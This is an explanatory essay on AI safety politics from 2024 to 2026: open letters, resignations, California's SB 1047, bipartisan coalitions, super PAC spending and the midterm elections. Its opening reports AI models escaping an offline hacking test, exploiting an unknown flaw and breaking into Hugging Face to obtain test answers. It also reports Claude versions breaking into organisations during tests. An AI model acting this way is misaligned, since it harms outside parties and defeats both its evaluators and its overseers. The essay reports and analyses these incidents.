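In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a hacking test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might have the test answers. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed days later that three versions of its Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access.

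The OpenAI models broke into another company's computers as a way to get a good score on an exam, which is what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would lead one to expect. At the 2015 symposium, Yann LeCun had doubted that machines would do harm without human instincts, but the models needed no such instincts to break in. OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and the exam rewarded hacking, so the incident is weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

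On 28 July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By 6 October the statement had 1,386 signatures. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the 2023 call for a pause.

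The new letter asked for less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it called for preparations to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It also avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown" and did not describe the dangers in full, so people who disagreed about how great the danger was, or when to act, could sign. The Future of Life Institute had used the same method in 2015.

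The signatories disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new rules would not become excessive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another laboratory, valued the letter mainly because it helped create common knowledge, which had also been the purpose of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

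Sam Altman did not sign, although he said in an interview that day that developers might have to slow down. He wanted to avoid anything that felt like "regulatory capture" or "collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. This concern is serious because a few leading companies that agree on how fast to develop AI may also be protecting themselves from competitors, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. The government involvement requested in the letter would help, but the largest companies would still have the most influence on the rules.

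An informal poll suggests that companies would do little extra safety work on their own. Kokotajlo asked for a show of hands from an audience of about 100 people, some 40 of whom worked at leading AI companies, on how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of that lead, which would leave about one month for extra safety work.

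### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

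Coxon wanted the laboratories to coordinate and thought the Hugging Face break-in had made an agreement between American companies more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was doing its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is his own guess, but his statement about the plan is better evidence, because he would be among the first to know of a plan and had nothing obvious to gain by denying that Anthropic had one.

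Ben Goertzel directed research at MIRI before he attacked its arguments in 2010. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the companies and that a network of effective altruists helped him get attention. Coxon said he decided to resign on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, according to the Greek site Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*. Coxon had belonged to London's rationalist community, which grew out of Yudkowsky's writing.

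Goertzel's point affects how people should read the resignation. Coxon's departure is weaker evidence about the laboratories if he arrived worried than if he changed his mind because of what he saw there, though he still had inside knowledge that most critics lack. He also gave up shares in the company, which by Goertzel's own account would have vested two months later. The publicity campaign, if there was one, has no bearing on whether Hubinger told the truth about Anthropic's plans.

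Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objects in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slower progress towards superintelligence does nothing about the danger of reaching it. He wants governments to ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone. He is right unless researchers use the extra time to make progress on alignment, in which case a slowdown does reduce the risk. Companies have also shown more willingness to accept a slowdown than a ban.

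China's government dismissed the American executives' fears as scaremongering, Newsit reports. Earlier that summer, China's top diplomat had said that Beijing was speeding up plans for a global organisation for AI cooperation. China may therefore be willing to negotiate about AI in general, but by then it had not expressed support for slowing down, and every serious plan for a halt requires its agreement.

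### Team Human

The campaign that followed, Team Human, was aimed at people unfamiliar with AI safety research. Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz launched it on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety. They recruited popular video makers, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, and asked viewers to sign a statement that begins "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, on Team Human's website, proposes tracking AI chips, reaching an agreement between the United States, China and other major nations, and creating a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

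The Center's one-sentence statement of 2023 had proposed nothing specific. The Center now supported a particular demand and let people choose their own reasons for supporting it. One of the video makers signed because of the Hugging Face break-in, another because of misinformation, and a third to protect the environment. This approach could unite people from the safety and ethics communities who would never agree on a list of dangers. It may also produce a coalition that splits when governments have to choose between, say, limiting the electricity that data centres use and limiting what the models can do.

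The organisers advertise that the video makers have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that many people subscribe to several channels and that subscribing does not mean signing. The video makers were not paid to join, although the Center separately sponsors some videos about AI safety. Team Human also cites a September poll in which 68 per cent of voters supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. This shows that the idea is popular, but not how many people would still support it if it cost them money or changed how they voted.

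The Center promised to deliver the signatures to legislators in Washington and Brussels that autumn. By early December 2026 no government had agreed to a halt.

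## 2024–2026: party politics and coalitions across party lines

Halting AI development, or even passing a modest safety law, requires politicians' votes, and American politicians mostly vote with their party. The safety groups feared that if one party took up their cause, the other would oppose it for that reason alone. However, the first big fight over an AI safety law was between members of the same party.

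### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Its sponsors included Encode Justice, which Sneha Revanur had founded at 15, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules.

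Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Opponents feared that the threat of lawsuits would drive start-ups away and stop companies from publishing their models. Some pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might profit from the bill. He gave up his shares. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

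California's Democratic-led legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models would miss smaller ones used in risky settings and could give the public a false sense of security. The largest models are still a sensible place to start because they are the most likely to develop a dangerous ability first, although any fixed threshold will go out of date as training methods improve.

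A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York then passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which the state legislator Alex Bores had written. In May 2026, after six years of campaigning, Revanur told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that political advocacy was still one of the most neglected ways to make AI go well.

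### The charge from the White House

National Republicans began to describe AI regulation as a left-wing project while the Californians were still arguing. Their July 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, later called Anthropic a "left-wing" company that used "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Sacks also accused the company of hiring Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for Biden's policies.

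The charge had some basis, since Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to AI safety, has also given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic campaigns. But it is wrong as a history of the ideas. The Singularity Institute's most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a prominent conservative, and in 2000 Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to evade government regulation.

Republicans disagreed among themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. In 2026 Trump dismissed claims about AI risk as a "hoax", but on 29 September that year he published an accord in which six companies promised internal controls and outside assessments of their safety work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that these promises are voluntary and hardly go beyond what the companies were already doing. The accord says that it may make sense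 to turn them into law.

### Advice on avoiding a party label

Some people in effective altruism wanted to keep AI safety from becoming a prominent political issue. They drew on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argue that a small circle of officials and experts can adjust policy gradually while the public ignores an issue, but that policy can change suddenly in either direction once the parties campaign on it. For example, American gun control was mostly a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association and turned it towards defending gun rights. On this view, safety groups should present AI as a technical problem, work through expert meetings and confidential incident reports, and keep some distance from the AI ethics community, which Republicans associate with the left.

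This advice came too late, because the best-known safety groups had all asked for the public's attention by the end of 2023. People who never discuss politics openly are also likely to misjudge the government they hope to influence.

The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* recommends that AI safety organisations take no position on political issues other than AI, and that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves. Safety groups have to argue about treaties and limits on computing power because that is their work, but the essay argues that every opinion on immigration or the Middle East puts off somebody who might have agreed with them about AI. It gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth and posts about housing policy between her television appearances. Her views on housing may be correct, but people will start to wonder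 how worried she is about the asteroid. The essay also recommends looking for champions in both parties.

Others want to go further and have openly partisan advocates on each side, as many successful lobbies do. A Republican legislator is more likely to listen to someone who agrees with him about taxes. But much of the safety community leans left, so hiring Republicans can look like an attempt to hide this. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, has accused effective altruists of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover".

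One reader of the asteroid essay thought seeking political balance was a mistake. He argued that the left already wanted strict rules for AI companies, and that safety researchers who kept away from the left had ended up working for those companies and speeding up the race. The essay's author replied that many people on the left thought AI was a scam, which was a poor basis for an alliance on superintelligence, and that Republicans held power.

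The author's point about the left is weaker now that Senator Bernie Sanders holds briefings on the dangers of AI. But the Senate's voting rules are still a reason to approach both parties. A single party could pass a state law like California's, but most federal laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and a treaty for a worldwide halt, like the one MIRI drafted, would need 67 if all the senators voted. Neither party is likely to have that many seats soon.

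### Climate change and the ozone layer

People who fear a partisan split usually have climate change in mind. Campaigners said they were saving the planet for everyone's children, but American voters still divided by party. The asteroid essay blames fossil fuel companies, which spent decades presenting climate action as a left-wing cause. It also blames activists who took up other progressive causes, and the proposed remedies, since the left already favored regulation and international agreements.

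The history of climate politics mostly supports the warning. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appeared together in a television advertisement calling for action on the climate. Three years later, while running for president, Gingrich called it one of the dumbest things he had done. A joint appearance by famous opponents can therefore do very little good once primary voters object. More self-disciplined activists might not have prevented this, because the oil and coal industries had reason to fight them anyway.

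AI also differs from coal in ways that help the safety groups. Whole regions earn their living from fossil fuels, and their politicians defend the industry. Few voters work for an AI company, and many fear that AI will take their jobs. A Republican who criticises AI companies may lose donors, but will lose fewer voters than one who criticises coal in West Virginia.

The response to ozone depletion is a hopeful comparison for AI. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, and the U.S. Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 while Ronald Reagan was president. But satellites could measure the hole, and DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, expected to sell substitutes. AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, but nobody can measure how close a catastrophe is, and the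 companies have no safer product that would earn them as much as superintelligence might. Better wording alone won't provide such a measurement or a profitable substitute.

### New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute tried to recruit people from both parties before either party had settled its position. From 26 to 28 January 2026, it brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Max Tegmark had invited them after a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that they did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The guests included conservative academics, church leaders, union representatives, Trump supporters and people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

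The Future of Life Institute's event page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints as participants. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foresight Institute also sent people.

The institute deliberately invited nobody from the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, had seen companies dominate the discussion at other events because of their size and money. Her colleague Anthony Aguirre's reason was that some of the people who had endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2017 now ran companies racing one another to AGI, and that the US government, which could have restrained them, was supporting them.

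| | Asilomar, 2017 | New Orleans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 150, mainly researchers, executives and donors | About 90, mainly from campaign groups, unions, churches and think tanks |
| Leading AI companies | OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Facebook took part | None |
| Result | 23 principles | 33 principles |
| Support for the least popular principle | At least 90 per cent | 94 per cent |
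| Superintelligence | Build it only for the benefit of all humanity | Prohibit it until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Main way to get results | Researchers and companies restrain themselves | The public presses governments to restrain companies |

The institute published the declaration on 4 March. The principles would give people an off switch for powerful systems, bar AI from legal personhood and require labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts before release, as drug makers test medicines. Executives could face criminal penalties if their products caused catastrophic harm. The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration, and only one of the 33 principles mentions superintelligence.

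The list gave very different people a reason to sign. The endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice signed as individuals, alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell. So did Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. The principles on privacy, monopolies and corporate liability covered much of what ethics researchers had found missing from the 2023 letter.

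Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, said broad coalitions are attractive because legislators can resist a union that campaigns alone for children's safety, but get nervous when other unions, churches and members of the opposing party join it.

The agreement was looser than the list of names suggests. Signatories accepted only the "spirit" of the principles. Neither the ACLU nor the Heritage Foundation is among the endorsing organisations. The 94 per cent figure comes from a group the institute picked, and the event page lists at least 12 institute employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the new allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

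In February the institute had also begun an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It planned to spend up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). All five states were due to elect a senator in November, but as a charity the institute could not support or oppose any candidate.

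### What voters of each party told pollsters

The institute also paid for a survey of 1,004 likely voters, which it published as *New Poll* (2026). Respondents chose between two descriptions of how AI should develop. In one, people stay in charge, the law protects children and privacy, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the other, AI advances fast with few rules, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, including 89 per cent of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73 per cent of those who voted for Trump.

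The institute wrote both descriptions, and one of them combines half a dozen popular things, so a voter who only wanted to protect children had no better option. The results show that neither party's voters like the idea of unregulated AI, but the results also exaggerate the support for any particular law. On a separate question, 69 per cent favoured banning superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and 9 per cent were against, which leaves more than a fifth with no clear view.

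Polling from more neutral sources also finds little difference between the parties. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The divide in 2026 was mainly among politicians and donors. Voters often follow their party's leaders once those leaders take a firm position, so the agreement among voters may not last.

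### Buterin's objection

Much of the Future of Life Institute's wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who disliked what the institute had become. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of all their coins, whose value on paper soon passed $1 billion. Buterin expected the price to collapse, so he hurried to give the coins away, including a large share to the institute. It sold its share for about $500 million, far more than he had thought possible and 50 times what Musk had given in 2015.

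CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports Buterin's explanation that the institute had shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work on peace and better public reasoning, but had since turned to cultural and political campaigns. He feared that large sums of political money could provoke a backlash and produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile". Governments might, for example, ban open models or let one approved company take over AI development. He wrote that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy". Buterin prefers defensive technology and had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems.

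According to Buterin, the institute replied that AGI was closer than it had been in 2021, and that AI companies had since built up large lobbying budgets that somebody had to counter.

That is a fair reason to spend more on politics, but it doesn't address the danger Buterin described. The New Orleans declaration partly does, because it opposes AI monopolies and says that AI must not curtail free speech. But a ban on superintelligence would still need inspectors with real power, and the declaration doesn't explain how to keep them in check. Secure hardware, though, would do little against a superintelligence that its makers could not control. Buterin's warning about a backlash proved accurate in 2026, though the clearest case involved the AI industry's money.

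### Republicans who recruit Republicans

Humans First, which grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, was another attempt at a joint movement, but it did not stay joint for long. In March 2026 it held a public meeting at a New York church. One organiser came from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, and another had worked on Bannon's programme. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that half an hour into the meeting, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X.

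A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she says of the original plan, "In theory, it was a great idea," but she had concluded that the left and the right used different words and worked in different ways. Some Trump supporters suspected effective altruists had put a conservative label on their own programme. Kremer replied that the group had separated from the Center before she took over and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

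In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the conservative version's letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The mixed version probably could not have achieved this. The proposal was stricter than SB 1047, which would not have required approval.

The Alliance for Secure AI also tries to persuade conservatives. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads it, helped build the Tea Party movement and managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas. His wife, Randan Steinhauser, recruits religious leaders. She argues that people who believe God made humans in his image have a duty to defend them. In an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*, Brendan Steinhauser named Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as Republicans who had understood the issue early. He conceded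 that Democrats had been quicker to see its political value. This worried Shapira so much that he had recently announced he was a Republican, to show that a Republican could fear superintelligence.

### The price of a broad coalition

The groups that defeated the 2025 moratorium agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI, which made it harder for them to accept a compromise in 2026. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill of nearly 300 pages that would have applied the strictest state rules on frontier AI nationwide. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

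Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, responded with advertisements against Trahan. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The policy writer Anton Leicht complains in *The Flood* that the advertisements ignored what the bill would do for safety.

Leicht liked the draft, but his argument doesn't depend on whether it was good. He argues that a coalition of unions, child safety groups and populists is very effective at blocking bills but can't easily trade state powers for rules on frontier AI, because most of its members care more about the state laws. Politicians who see what happened to Trahan, he adds, may also decide that it is safer to propose nothing. He admits that her bill would probably have failed anyway.

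### Two networks of political money

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network with more than $100 million in funding. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry, which had frightened politicians in 2024 by spending heavily against its critics. Leading the Future supports light federal rules that would replace state laws.

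Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action to oppose it. The 501(c)(4) organisation has one PAC for Republican candidates, another for Democrats and a third for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Separate committees let it address each party's voters in their own terms, which Humans First had failed to do with a single organisation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February and had doubled that by September, The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports. The money helped Public First compete, but it also strengthened Sacks' argument, because Anthropic was paying to help elect the people who would write the rules it would have to obey.

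The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. The campaign against him also lost Leading the Future some support, because OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October its only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, also said he would give no more.

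Both networks then became more cautious. They put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The final figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

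| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules, with states free to pass their own | Light federal rules in place of state laws |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41, with two races still undecided when the article appeared |

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. In South Carolina, where the result was in doubt, its committees and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, and she lost. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

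Public First helped to elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will sit in Congress from January 2027. It also supported Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. The group wants allies in both parties, but several of its Republican candidates lost and it did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Republicans lost across the country on election night, so AI was probably not the reason.

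Very little of this money started a public debate about AI. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs and found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. A candidate who wins with the help of such advertisements has reason to be grateful to a donor but has no mandate from voters on AI.

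### Data centres and the November vote

Two days after the election, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy published a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026). AI companies had become unpopular, and in the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. But voters were angry about several things, and the risk from superintelligence was not high among them.

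The clearest votes concerned data centres, the large buildings that house AI companies' computers. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used local unease about them to defeat Republican incumbents. People who live near a planned data centre worry about its effect on their electricity bills and their town. They can vote against it for those reasons and still use a chatbot every day. Moving the project to the next county would do little for someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction. Enough local bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but few voters were asked whether they wanted to slow it.

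Even general dislike of AI probably did not decide most races. In polls before the election, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would determine their vote. Democrats also won in places where other grievances against Trump's party would explain the result. Graham's defeat is weak evidence for Carson's claim that "being pro-data center can't help you", because it was a single upset in a national wave.

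The election brought the parties' leaders closer to the split that the safety groups had feared. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. Republican strategists, however, told Miller and her colleagues that their own party's talk of beating China had failed with voters, which gives Republicans a reason to change their message rather than defend the companies. Democrats cannot regulate AI alone, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.
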